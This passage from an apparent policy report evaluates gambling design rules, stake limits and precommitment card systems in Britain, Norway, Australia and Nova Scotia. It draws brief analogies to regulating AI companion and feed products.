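| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Spins with a stake above £10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Accounts losing over £50 in a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing over £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
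| Accounts losing over £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The average session became shorter, and the Commission concluded that play had become less intense. This fairly describes the average session but not online slots as a whole. People started about 20% more sessions, so the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%, even though their share of all sessions fell. Total spins rose by 2.5%, and revenue from slots kept growing.

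Dividing spins by sessions gives about 182 spins per session before the changes and 155 after. People may have played less at each visit, they may have split the same amount of play into more visits, or new players may have tried the games briefly. Only the first explanation would clearly be a success for the rules.

The Commission had worried that people would make up for slower games by betting more on each spin. They apparently did not, since the share of spins with stakes above each threshold from £2 to £100 fell. The number of stakes above £100 fell by more than half, from 396,442 to 174,943. However, some companies introduced their own maximum stakes for slots around this time, which could easily explain much of the fall in the largest stakes.

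Monthly losses changed little. The largest relative fall, about a tenth, was among accounts that lost over £1,000. This is encouraging because regulators should care most about these losses. But companies were also contacting more customers whose play looked risky, and the data don't show how much of the change was due to the design rules.

### What players reported

The survey asked people who had played online slots in the past year whether they agreed with a series of statements. The September 2021 wave came before the deadline for the changes and the other two came after it.

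| Statement | September 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am aware of how long I spend playing | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| I am aware of how much money I spend | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| I spend more time than I intend to | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| I spend more than I can afford to lose | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| I have recently experienced a "binge" | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| I play on several tabs, browsers or accounts at once | 31% | 17% | 22% |
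| I enjoy playing online slots | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Number of respondents | 325 | 268 | 330 |

The clearest improvement was a fall in playing several games at once. Among people who had played in the past four weeks, the share who said they at least sometimes spent more than they could afford also fell, from 56% to 48%, which the Commission considered statistically significant. Enjoyment did not fall, so there is no sign that the rules spoiled the games for people who had no problem with them.

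Several measures showed no clear, lasting improvement. Reported binges were back at their original level by March. Awareness of time and money hardly changed, even though the new display was meant to improve it. The share of people playing longer than they intended fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance. With about 300 respondents per wave, each of these percentages could be off by around five points. The questions also covered a whole year, so even in March 2022 some people may have been describing games they played before the rules took effect.

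Complaints about online gambling companies fell only slightly, from 189,194 a year to 186,053, and the figures do not separate slots from other products. The Commission received few complaints about the rules, mostly about the loss of autoplay. Surprisingly, the most common reason people gave was that they were now less aware of their gambling. Some pointed out that they could replace autoplay with "auto clicker" software.

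The Commission found no sizeable growth in revenue from other gambling products, so there is little sign that spending moved elsewhere within the licensed market. It also saw no evidence of a shift to illegal websites, but accepted that their size is very hard to measure. By 2023, neither the test laboratories nor the Commission's own monitoring had found a new game that broke the rules, but a supplier later agreed to pay a penalty for a breach (Mamudi, 2026, *Stakelogic agrees £122,835 penalty for breaching online slot rules*).

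### How much of the change the rules caused

The assessment had no control group. Every licensed company had to comply, so the Commission could only compare players with their own earlier behaviour, and other conditions changed over the same period. England's lockdown restrictions had ended in July 2021, in the middle of the "before" period, and new restrictions followed in December as the Omicron variant spread. These changes could have moved gambling online or affected how much money people had to spend.

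Some of the other complications, such as the voluntary stake caps and the extra contact with risky players, would make the rules look more effective than they were. But members of the industry's main trade association had already adopted many of the changes voluntarily, so some of the "before" data came from games that complied, which would make the rules look less effective. Because all the measures began at the same time, nobody can say which of them mattered.

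Later data suggest that long sessions were becoming less common anyway. According to the Gambling Commission, 6.6% of slots sessions lasted more than an hour in July to September 2023, and 6.1% did a year later, although no new design rule for slots had taken effect in between. The fall in 2021 and 2022 was faster, which is some evidence that the rules contributed, but a before-and-after comparison also counts any decline that would have happened without them.

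The speed limit also probably did not affect most players. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), the average slots session in early 2025 lasted 17 minutes and included 136 spins. That is one spin every 7.5 seconds, a third of the speed the rule allows. These averages do not show how fast the fastest players spin, and some session time may be idle. Still, a 2.5-second minimum mainly restrains people who play much faster than usual. They may well be the people who most need it, but the assessment could not check this because the survey included too few people with gambling problems to analyse separately.

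### The 2025 extension to casino games

On 17 January 2025, Britain extended most of these rules to other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack. The Gambling Commission banned companies from offering autoplay, speed-up features or tools for playing several games at once, and from celebrating losses. Each game must last at least five seconds, twice the minimum for slots. This minimum applies to poker against the house but not to poker between players. After consulting the industry and others, the Commission made several of the standards less demanding than it had first proposed.

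There is no formal assessment of the extension, but the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to June 2025* (2025) covers the first full quarter after it. In the category that includes casino games, people placed 679 million bets between April and June 2025, 20% fewer than a year earlier. Their losses fell by only 4%, from £150.8 million to £144.8 million. The average loss per bet therefore rose from about 18p to 21p.

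One company's reclassification of some of its products could explain nearly all of this pattern. In mid-2024, the company began classing them as slots, according to Commission commentary that SoloAzar, a gambling news site, reproduced. Slots players lose only about 3p per bet. If losses per bet were similar on the reclassified products, moving 172 million bets out of the casino category would have cut that category's losses by about £5 million, close to the actual fall of £6 million. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the rules' effects, including whether people bet more on each game when games became slower.

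Comparing the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 avoids this problem, because both came after the reclassification and almost entirely after the new rules. Casino bets were 6% higher in January to March 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and losses were 11% higher. The rules may have had an effect at first, but they did not stop the market from growing.

Rules for physical machines will take effect later than those for websites. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that new Category B machines, which include the B3 type, must show the player's net position and must not have turbo or slam-stop features. *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards* (Evans, 2026) adds that they must send alerts to staff in real time. The January 2025 proposals, summarized in the law firm Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*, also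 included a ban on celebrating losses. Unlike websites in 2021, existing machines are exempt from the new standards, so players will go on using machines without these protections until venues replace them.

### Forced breaks in Norway

A forced break is a more intrusive design rule because it stops the game even if the player wants to continue. The best evidence comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, which requires every online player to have an account and can therefore see what players do after a break.

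*The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 218,523 sessions by 7,190 people who played the company's video lottery terminals, a type of gambling machine, between January and March 2018. After an hour of play, the terminal ended the session and made the player wait 90 seconds. This happened to everyone, so the researchers could not observe people who played past the hour without a break. They matched the interrupted sessions with similar ones that had ended just short of an hour.

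The break made no significant difference to how much people staked in their next session or how long it lasted. People spent more in the 24 hours after an interrupted session than after a matched session without a break. The researchers think this is probably because heavier gamblers are more likely to reach the one-hour mark. That seems right, since someone who chooses to stop after 58 minutes is a different kind of player from someone who would have carried on. This difference between the groups also means the study cannot show that the break was useless. However, the team's later papers describe the same study as finding higher stakes and longer sessions after the breaks, so the 2019 result is best treated as inconclusive.

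In a later randomized trial, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) assigned 21,129 of Norsk Tipping's online players to breaks of different lengths after each hour of play. The trial ran for five weeks in 2020 and produced 156,989 breaks. Some players also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. The table shows the groups that did not see these figures.

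| Forced break | Median further wait before betting | Further wait after the longest quarter of breaks | Median change in amount bet, hour after compared with hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | at least 3.0 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | at least 9.1 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | at least 39.9 minutes | −17% |

After a 90-second break, people were betting again within 36 seconds half the time. The 15-minute break worked much better. People typically stayed away for several minutes longer than they had to, and in a quarter of cases for at least 40. Information about the day's losses made no clear difference, but a logout button lengthened the wait by an estimated 24%.

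The fall in the amount bet is weak evidence that the breaks worked. Breaks tend to interrupt unusually heavy sessions, and the betting that follows is likely to be lighter anyway, as Hopfgartner and colleagues themselves point out. The trial had no group without a break, and the length of the break made no consistent difference to the fall. IAGR's *Research review*, from an international association of gambling regulators, nonetheless treats the fall as a sign that all three breaks may reduce excessive betting.

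People also did not get used to stopping. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the benefit of longer breaks disappeared when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer than before. About 97% of players in every group gambled with the company again after the trial, so longer breaks did not drive many customers away for good, though some may have used other sites during the wait. Norsk Tipping adopted the 15-minute break in 2021.

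An even longer break had a large effect at a British online casino, at least for the rest of the day. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, studied a company that began blocking customers for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. The proportion of these customers who made no further deposit that day rose from 27% to 68%, and the proportion who placed no further bets rose from 0.1% to 45%. Part of this may be an artefact, because a break that starts shortly before midnight covers the rest of the day. The next day, customers were about as likely to deposit as those before the change and slightly more likely to bet (71% compared with 66%), so some may only have postponed their gambling.

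Forced breaks also show how much the wording of a standard matters. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), an order from Norway's gambling regulator, describes a customer who played at Norsk Tipping's online casino for nearly two hours in August 2025 without getting the compulsory break. The customer had reached the one-hour mark during a bonus round that lasted 43 minutes. The software did not count bonus play as play, so it treated the customer as having already taken a break.

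Norsk Tipping withdrew the two games with this type of bonus round, but in other games players could still win one set of bonus spins after another for more than 15 minutes. The company argued that the regulations did not define "an hour of play", and drew a comparison with its electronic Advent calendar. Lotteritilsynet replied that few people think they are gambling around the clock from 1 to 24 December, but that a person who is sitting and playing is playing. It gave the company until 15 November 2026 to fix the problem or face daily fines. Such long bonus rounds are rare, and the regulator found none in its own test play, learning of the flaw after the customer contacted the company.

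### Which rules changed behaviour

The strongest evidence is for breaks of 15 minutes or more, which reliably keep people away from a game for longer than the break. But the Norwegian trial measured only how soon people returned and how much they bet in the following hour, not whether they lost less over the month. Norsk Tipping caps its customers' losses, so the results might differ at a company that does not.

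Britain's package of rules for slots probably shortened some sessions and made it less common to play several games at once. Its effect on losses was small at best. There is good laboratory evidence that celebrating losses misleads people about how much they are winning, but nobody has measured the separate effect of banning these celebrations on real gambling. The ban may still be justified because it protects people from deception, even if it doesn't reduce play.

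Informing players seems to have the least effect. The British display left awareness unchanged, and the Norwegian feedback had little or no effect. Auer and Griffiths cite an earlier study of about 50,000 online gamblers in which fewer than 1% stopped after a pop-up message told them they had played 1,000 slot games in a row. A redesigned message more than doubled the share who stopped, but it was still below 2%. These results suggest that rules that only require chatbots to remind users to take a break may do little.

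None of these studies showed that a design rule reduced harm. The Commission wanted to know whether fewer slots players had become problem gamblers, but it could not tell because the 2018 and 2021 health surveys used different methods and its new survey had not started. In 2018, 8.5% of people who played online slots, casino or bingo games were problem gamblers, and there is no comparable figure for the period after the rules took effect.

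The Commission could have gathered better evidence. Online companies can give different customers different versions of a game, as Norsk Tipping did with its breaks. If the Commission had let companies introduce the slots rules for a random half of accounts first, even six months of data would have shown how the rules affected people's losses.

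## Limits on the stake

Most design rules slow a game down or make it less misleading. A stake limit instead caps the amount bet on each game, which is a different term in the loss formula. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on celebrating losses, because checking whether a bet is over £2 requires no judgement. Britain has tightened its limits three times since 2015. One change barely affected what people spent, and another eliminated a product within months.

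### What the formula predicts

The roulette wheel on the fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs) in British betting shops has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake. The house therefore keeps an average of 1/37 of every bet, or 2.7%. The rules required at least 20 seconds between spins, which allowed 180 spins an hour. At that speed, the expected loss is about £486 an hour at £100 a spin (£100 × 180 × 1/37) and just under £10 an hour at £2 a spin.

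A £2 limit protects people much less on a fast slot game than on a slower game. The same terminals offered category B3 slots, which had a £2 maximum stake but could take a new bet every 2.5 seconds. The table assumes that slots return 92% of stakes, as in the earlier example, and that the player always bets the maximum at the fastest legal speed.

| Game | Maximum stake | Spins per hour | Expected loss per hour |
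|---|---|---|---|
| FOBT roulette until April 2019 | £100 | 180 | £486 |
| FOBT roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 180 | £10 |
| B3 slot in a betting shop | £2 | 1,440 | £230 |
| Online slot, ages 18 to 24, since May 2025 | £2 | 1,440 | £230 |
| Online slot, ages 25 and over, since April 2025 | £5 | 1,440 | £576 |

On these assumptions, an online slot at today's £5 limit costs more per hour than the £100 roulette that Parliament restricted. The slot would cost less only if it returned more than about 93% of stakes to players. At 96%, it would cost £288 an hour.

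Few people play like this, so these figures are best read as upper bounds. In suppliers' data from 2015, roulette spins were about 37 seconds apart on average, which would reduce the £486 to about £260. Online slots players also average only about one spin every seven seconds.

The expected loss leaves out luck, which mattered a lot at £100 a spin. For someone who bet £100 on red 180 times in an hour, the standard deviation would be about £1,340, so they would lose more than £2,000 in roughly one such hour in eight. Over the same number of spins at £2, they would rarely lose more than £65. The lower limit therefore reduces the average loss and almost rules out the sudden losses that had worried the government.

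### The £50 threshold of 2015

In April 2015 Britain tried a softer rule. It kept the £100 maximum but required anyone betting more than £50 on a spin to use an account with verified contact details or get approval from shop staff. The government hoped that account statements and conversations with staff would help people stay in control.

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport, the ministry responsible, reported on the first six months in its *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016). Compared with the same months of 2014, people bet about £6.2 billion less in stakes above £50 and £5.1 billion more in stakes of £40 to £50. At a house edge of 1/37, the net fall of £1.1 billion would have saved players about £30 million.

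The department suggested that players shifted to lower stakes either because they had become more careful or because they just wanted to stay anonymous. It considered the figures broadly consistent with a successful policy, which seems generous. Only 5% to 7% of sessions used a verified account and about 1% involved approval at the counter, so few players can have received the information or staff contact that the rule was meant to provide. The average time between roulette spins also hardly changed (37.2 seconds before and 37.3 after), though it would probably have risen if players had started thinking harder about each bet.

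Forrest and McHale (2017), in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, used a longer run of data, with weekly summaries of play from machine manufacturers covering February 2014 to October 2016. Many of the figures were already rising or falling before the rule, so the researchers usually compared later figures with both the level just before April 2015 and the level expected from the earlier trend.

Bets above £50 fell sharply as soon as the rule took effect. They recovered a little in 2016 as more people opened accounts, but in October 2016 the total amount bet this way was still less than half its old level. After a period of adjustment, however, an increase in bets just under £50 offset almost all of the fall, which suggests that little of the money had moved online. Apparently it had not moved to slots on the machines either, because slots play continued along its previous trend.

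Two £50 spins have the same expected loss as one £100 spin and take twice as long. Forrest and McHale found roughly this shift in play after the rule took effect. Average sessions became longer and included more spins, and the number of sessions rose significantly in every duration band above 45 minutes. Sessions with losses of hundreds of pounds became more common, although they had already been increasing before the rule. Forrest and McHale thought it unlikely that the rule had reduced harm.

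The sessions were anonymous, so Forrest and McHale could not follow individual players from £100 bets to £50 bets. They inferred the switch from matching totals. They also had no comparison group, and the government had raised the tax on these machines a month before the rule took effect. Still, the inference is strong, because high bets fell exactly when the rule took effect and betting just under the threshold rose.

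Most players treated £50 as a hard maximum, so the episode is also some evidence about what a real cut to £50 would have done. Forrest and McHale were careful not to extend this to deeper cuts, which would also affect players who bet less than £50. Under a £50 limit, a person who used to bet £100 a spin can bet the same total in two spins. Under a £2 limit, they would need 50 spins, which would take nearly 17 minutes at the fastest legal speed.

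### The cut from £100 to £2

The UK government's next rule, *The Gaming Machine (Miscellaneous Amendments and Revocation) Regulations 2018* (2018), cut the maximum stake on B2 games, the legal category of FOBT roulette, to £2. Players could no longer exceed the limit by using an account or going through a member of staff. Both Houses of Parliament approved the regulations, which took effect on 1 April 2019. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) cover the first full year under the new limit, and the pandemic affected only the last 11 days of that year.

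| | Year to March 2019 | Year to March 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield from B2 games | £1.2 billion | £12 million | −99.0% |
| Yield from B3 games | £1.1 billion | £1.5 billion | +39.5% |
| Yield from all gambling machines | £2.8 billion | £2.1 billion | −25.6% |
| Yield from online betting, bingo and casino | £5.3 billion | £5.7 billion | +8.1% |
| Yield from all gambling except lotteries | £10.7 billion | £10.2 billion | −4.5% |
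| Betting shops at the end of the year | 8,320 | 7,681 | −7.7% |

The limit left roulette legal but in effect banned it, because at £2 a spin a shop would earn less than £10 an hour from even a customer who never paused, while slots on the same terminal could earn many times more. Yield also fell abruptly. According to an earlier edition of the same statistics, B2 yield was 46.4% lower in the year to September 2019 than in the year to March. Only half of the later period came after the cut, so the fall is about what one would expect if yield had collapsed in April.

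Players' losses on machines fell by £719 million in the first year. B3 games gained £435 million, about 38% of what B2 games lost, and online gambling gained £426 million. Slots play and online gambling were already growing before the cut, so some of these gains would probably have happened anyway. If both gains came entirely from former roulette players, about three quarters of the lost B2 yield would have moved to other gambling. That is close to the official forecast, reported by The Independent, that £1.3 billion of £1.8 billion in FOBT losses would shift to other gambling. The true share is probably lower, but nobody has established by how much.

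Some commonly quoted figures exaggerate the change in the shops. *FOBTs* (2022), a post on Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, a blog that opposed the cut, reports from official data that betting shops had 33,685 B2 machines and 31 B3 machines in 2017/18. Four years later they had 7 B2 machines and 24,339 B3 machines. Much of this was probably a change of label, since the same terminals could run both kinds of game. The total number of machines fell by about 28%, and the shops' yield from them fell by 42%. Some of that fall was due to the pandemic, which kept shops closed for part of 2021/22.

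Shop closures are also hard to attribute to the cut. The number of betting shops had been falling for years before April 2019. It was down to 5,510 in the latest figures, reported in December 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission: GB GGY £4.7bn*). The 639 closures in the first year are consistent with a sudden loss of machine income, but the pandemic and the move to online betting make the later figures much less informative about the cut's effect.

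The fall in total machine yield did not last either. According to the Gambling Commission, yield was back to £2.6 billion in 2024/25, compared with £2.8 billion in the year before the cut, though prices had risen considerably in between. In early 2026 the average betting-shop machine session lasted 132 spins and cost the player £12.48, or about 9.5p per spin. If the games return 92% of the money staked, the average stake was roughly £1.20. Many players must therefore be betting at or near the £2 limit, which suggests that the limit still reduces their losses per spin.

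It is much less clear whether the cut reduced harm. The most detailed figures, in the Gambling Commission's *Cross venue category B gaming machines data*, cover April to September of 2018 and of 2019 and come from only two machine suppliers. The Commission warns against using them for a full evaluation of the cut, and in September 2026 it added that it had probably counted some bingo venues' machines as arcade machines by mistake. In its *Government response to the consultation*, the UK government promised a review three years after the cut, but neither that review nor any independent study isolating the cut's effect appears to have been published.

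Treatment services provide a small piece of evidence. Zarb-Cousin (2020), who campaigned for the cut, reported that the share of people mentioning betting-shop machines to these services had fallen from 26.4% to 20.3%. This is encouraging, but a share can also fall because more people come forward with other problems, and many people seek help years after their gambling becomes serious. A fifth still mentioned the machines, which also fits the view that B3 slots cause problems of their own.

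Surveys cannot settle the matter. The Gambling Commission's estimate of problem gambling fell from 0.6% in the year to September 2020 to 0.3% a year later, but only 11 of the 4,018 respondents in the 2022 survey were problem gamblers, according to Velvet Glove, Iron Fist. A survey with so few cases could not detect the effect of a rule about one product, even without the pandemic.

### Limits for online slots

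Until 2025, Britain had no legal limit on online gambling stakes. A £5 limit for online slots took effect on 9 April 2025, followed on 21 May by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24. Under the UK's *Government response to consultation*, a company that could not reliably tell which customers were under 25 would have to apply the £2 limit to everyone. Every online customer has an account with a date of birth, so the age-based limit was much easier to enforce online than it would have been in a betting shop.

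The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026, the fourth quarter under the limits, with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began. The figures come from companies with about 70% of the online market. The last three rows of the table come from dividing the Commission's totals.

| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 | Change |
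|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | £689 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Active accounts in an average month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Sessions | 172 million | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | −2 minutes |
| Loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −5% |
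| Loss per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p | +5% |
| Loss per active account per month | £51 | £54 | +6% |

Sessions became shorter and players lost less in each one, but their total losses rose. Part of the apparent improvement may be due to measurement, because some companies changed their definition of session length during the year. If a company starts counting one long session as two short ones, the loss per session halves even though players lose the same amount. Loss per account, which doesn't depend on how sessions are defined, rose. Total playing time, calculated by multiplying the number of sessions by their average length, rose by about 4%, but the averages are rounded to the nearest minute, so the true change could be zero.

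The limits would have had to change a lot of behaviour to reverse the market's growth, but they applied to few bets. In the six months after the 2021 design rules, only 3.3% of spins had a stake above £2, so the £5 limit must have affected fewer than one spin in 30, assuming stakes had not changed much since then. Those spins account for a larger share of the money than their number suggests, so cutting them back should have lowered the average loss per spin if nothing else had changed. The average may not have fallen because ordinary bets became larger or games returned less to players.

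A comparison with earlier growth is slightly more favourable to the limits. Slots yield rose by 16% in the year to the third quarter of 2024, according to InterGame's *UKGC publishes new market impact data*. SBC News (2026) reported that it rose by 10%, to £788 million, in the last quarter of 2025, as part of a third record quarter in a row. The limits may have slowed the growth, or the market may have been slowing anyway after growing so quickly. Online casino yield across the whole industry still rose by 14.8% in 2025/26, to £5.7 billion, according to Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026).

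The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* listed three measures of success: lower average session losses among people at risk of harm, a weaker link between slots and problem gambling, and fewer people seeking treatment mainly because of online slots. Total yield was not one of them. The quarterly figures cannot be used to test any of the three, because they do not separate people at risk from everyone else. They also do not give separate results for customers under 25, for whom the limit is strictest.

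The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is carrying out an official evaluation. *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes interviews, focus groups, diary studies with young gamblers, surveys of customers and companies, and an analysis of data from several operators. The Gambling Commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026, and in May a minister told Parliament that the findings would appear later that year (Murray, 2026, *Gambling: Regulation*). They had apparently not appeared by early December.

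The age rule gives researchers an unusually good way to measure the effect of a stake limit, because people aged 24 and 25 are similar in most respects but the limit rises from £2 to £5 a spin at 25. If the operators' data include ages, researchers could see whether monthly losses or playing time jump when customers turn 25. They would learn more from this than from another year of market totals, and the Commission has ended the quarterly series those totals came from.

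### Australia's $1 proposal

Long before Britain's cuts, Australia's Productivity Commission recommended in its 2010 report on gambling that the maximum bet be lowered to $1 per button push, from the $5 or $10 that states generally allowed. It argued that most recreational players already bet less than $1, so the limit would mainly affect people with gambling problems, who tend to bet more. If a machine takes one spin every five seconds and returns 85% of the money bet, the expected loss is $108 an hour at $1 a spin and $1,080 at $10.

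The best experimental support for limiting stakes is the study in Australian venues in which a $1 maximum bet reduced losses but slower games did not. Harris and Griffiths report that people who played machines with that limit also made fewer bets, played for less time, and drank and smoked less while playing. But they warn that the study included too few problem gamblers to show how speed affects them, and that people may gamble more carefully while researchers are watching.

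The shorter play is surprising, since the British players of 2015 played for longer when their effective limit fell. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*, a larger observational study, is closer to the British result. It found that people placed more bets in games with a lower maximum bet. This does not show that low limits cause more play, because people who want a long, cheap session may choose those games. But the study's caution that small stakes might encourage habitual play is reasonable. The $1 experiment observed people briefly on altered machines, whereas the British data covered 18 months, during which regular customers could adapt.

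Australian governments did not adopt the $1 limit. *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* concludes that Australian jurisdictions have continued to ignore the Productivity Commission's recommendations on gambling machines. The study examines the Northern Territory, which loosened its rules by letting machines in pubs and clubs accept banknotes, up to a total of $1,000 at a time. Players' losses rose significantly, and the study concludes that this change was very likely the cause. A cap on how much cash a machine will hold therefore matters as well as a cap on the bet. It makes people stop and decide whether to put in more, which a low stake alone does not do.

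### Finding a stake in products that cost time

A stake limit controls how fast a player can lose money, but not how long they play or how much they lose in a month. A low limit therefore works well at preventing ruinous losses within half an hour, but much less well at curbing a habit of playing every evening.

Stake limits are hard to apply to the time people spend on AI products. The 2019 rule let people play a roulette terminal for an hour at a fiftieth of the old price, but no rule can reduce the time that an hour with an AI companion takes. A limit on minutes per day would restrict total use, so it is closer to a loss limit than to a stake limit.

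A stake limit carries over easily only to AI products that take money in small, repeated amounts. A legislature could cap the price of a random card draw in an app like Linky, much as Britain capped the price of a spin on a gambling machine. It would have to set the cap in pounds or dollars rather than in the app's own currency.

The nearest equivalent to a stake limit may be a limit on how much time a user commits with one decision. A gambler decides how much to risk on every spin, while someone who opens a feed with autoplay makes one decision for a whole series of videos. A rule could limit how long a feed runs before the user has to choose to continue. This would not by itself reduce anyone's viewing time, and many people would probably just press the button, since some Norwegian players returned within a minute of a 90-second break. The rule would do little for AI companions, because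 users already decide whether to send each message.

A regulator could also limit the emotional intensity of a companion's replies. Like a maximum stake, this is something the supplier sets for each interaction, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that it can affect attachment. The regulator would first need a way to measure emotional intensity that companies could not easily game. It would also need to know whether people would make up for less intense replies by talking to the companion for longer, as the roulette players did with smaller bets.

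## Player cards, precommitment and loss limits

A loss limit caps the total a person can lose in a day, month or year, however small each bet is. Enforcing it requires a record of what the player has already lost on other machines, so the player usually has to use a card or an account. Loss limits therefore raise privacy questions that rules about spin speed or maximum bets do not.

### How a limit follows the player

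YourPlay, in the Australian state of Victoria, is a typical precommitment system. A player registers for a card or picks up an anonymous "casual" one at a venue, chooses a PIN, and can then set a limit on losses or time. When the player inserts the card into a machine, a central system records the session and adds it to any earlier play with that card anywhere in the state.

*Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system originally worked. A message appeared when the player reached 75% of the limit and another at 90%. At the limit, the machine suspended play and gave the player the choice to stop or continue. Players who continued saw further messages showing how far past the limit they had gone.

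Precommitment systems differ in whether people can play without a card, who chooses the limit, and whether the machine stops when the player reaches it. Most fit one of four designs.

| Design | Can people play without a card? | Who sets the limit? | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary card | Yes | The player, if they want one | YourPlay in Victorian hotels and clubs, from 2015 |
| Mandatory card, optional limit | No | The player, if they want one | Nova Scotia, 2012 to 2014 |
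| Mandatory card, mandatory limit | No | The player | Crown Melbourne casino, from 2023 |
| Imposed ceiling | No | The operator or the law | Norsk Tipping, from 2016 |

### Voluntary cards

Every gambling venue in Victoria had the YourPlay equipment ready for the launch in December 2015, but hardly any customers used it. In 2017/18, YourPlay sessions accounted for 0.01% of the money bet on machines in hotels and clubs, and 170 venues recorded no use. Whetton and colleagues thought that 1% to 5% should have been achievable, based on similar schemes elsewhere.

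The venues were partly responsible. Researchers posing as customers made 157 visits to hotels and clubs and tried to join. Only 24 visits ended with a working card and the limit they had asked for. On 119 visits they failed altogether, because staff gave them either no card, a loyalty card instead, or a YourPlay card that did not work. On ten visits, staff discouraged them from joining. A venue that earns its money from customers' losses has little reason to help them set limits. Whetton and colleagues urged the regulator to start using the penalties available to it.

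The 0.01% therefore probably understates how many people would use a voluntary limit if someone offered them one properly. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2022), in *Gamblers' use of measures to prevent gambling problems and reduce harm*, cite a randomized trial with new online slots customers in Åland, an autonomous part of Finland. In the trial, 45% of customers set a deposit limit when the company prompted them at registration, 22% when it prompted them after their first deposit, and only 6.5% when it didn't prompt them. This is good evidence that the timing of the prompt matters, though it doesn't show that the limits people chose were low enough to protect them.

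YourPlay was used much more at the Melbourne casino, where people bet $2.3 billion with the card in 2018, compared with about $3.5 million in all of Victoria's hotels and clubs. But casino customers had a reason to use it besides controlling their gambling. Inserting a card whose limit had not been exceeded switched certain machines into "unrestricted mode", which removed protections such as the caps on bet size and spin speed, the ban on autoplay and the restriction on large banknotes.

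Many of these customers apparently set a limit only because the machine required one. Of the 29,992 people with a daily loss limit in January 2019, most of them casino customers, more than a quarter had chosen $500,000 or more. The median limit was $50,000 and the most common was $1 million. On an ordinary machine with an 85% return, someone betting $10 every five seconds for 24 hours would expect to lose about $26,000, so a limit of $1 million would never trigger even the first warning.

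Between 23% and 28% of people who used YourPlay said they were more aware of their spending, and between 24% and 29% said the system made it easier to keep to their limits. These people had chosen to use the card, so others might benefit less. The system cost an estimated $57.1 million up to 2018/19, and Whetton and colleagues concluded that it was poor value at such low levels of use.

A trial in New South Wales attracted even fewer people. From March to September 2024, 14 venues with 2,388 machines let customers play through a digital wallet, an account linked to their bank and verified identity. The Independent Panel on Gaming Reform's *Evaluation of the NSW Digital Gaming Wallet Trial 2024* found that 162 people had signed up by the end of August, but most worked in the industry. Only 14 were genuine, active users. The trial cost $3.4 million, according to the law firm Senet's *Victorian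 Parliament passes new pre-commitment and carded play legislation* (2025), or about $243,000 for each of those 14 users.

Nine of the 14 set a limit, averaging about $300 and three and a half hours a day, and only one person raised theirs during the trial. Nobody can draw conclusions about gambling harm from 14 volunteers, although these results look encouraging. Customers could still use cash, so the trial mainly showed that very few people will go through an identity check for a system that is little more convenient. An earlier trial at a club in the state had 260 participants but offers little more evidence about limits. According to Focus Gaming News' *Report released on first NSW cashless gaming trial*, ten people tried the limit-setting feature and five of them went over their limit.

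The panel nonetheless recommended a mandatory statewide system by 2028. News Of The Area (2026) reported in September that the government's plan keeps accounts voluntary and sets no timetable for deciding whether to go further.

### Mandatory cards with optional limits

The Canadian province of Nova Scotia made its My-Play card mandatory on all video lottery terminals in April 2012. Players had to insert a card but did not have to use its features for tracking or limiting their spending. In August 2014 the province announced that it would withdraw the system. The minister responsible, quoted by the Government of Nova Scotia (2014), said that the system had not reduced play by people with gambling addictions and that the vast majority of sessions did not use its main features. The system had cost nearly $20 million to install and run, according to GGB News' *Nova Scotia Drops Mandatory Play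 Tracking*.

The cards were also easy to get around. The Coast's *Liberals remove VLT tracking system* pointed out that nothing stopped people from setting high limits or signing up for several cards. The minister said that many gamblers were using more than one card in a session, according to CTV News' *N.S. government to scrap VLT tracking system*. Switching cards reset the running total to zero, so even a binding limit would have failed.

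My-Play did seem to put off casual players. The Government of Nova Scotia's *Gaming Revenue Unchanged* (2015) partly attributed growth in video lottery revenue to their return once the card had gone. Revenue from video lottery rose by a further $19 million the following year. In the Government of Nova Scotia's *Ticket Lottery Leads Increase in Gaming Revenue* (2016), the head of the provincial lottery corporation again cited returning players, along with the replacement of old terminals.

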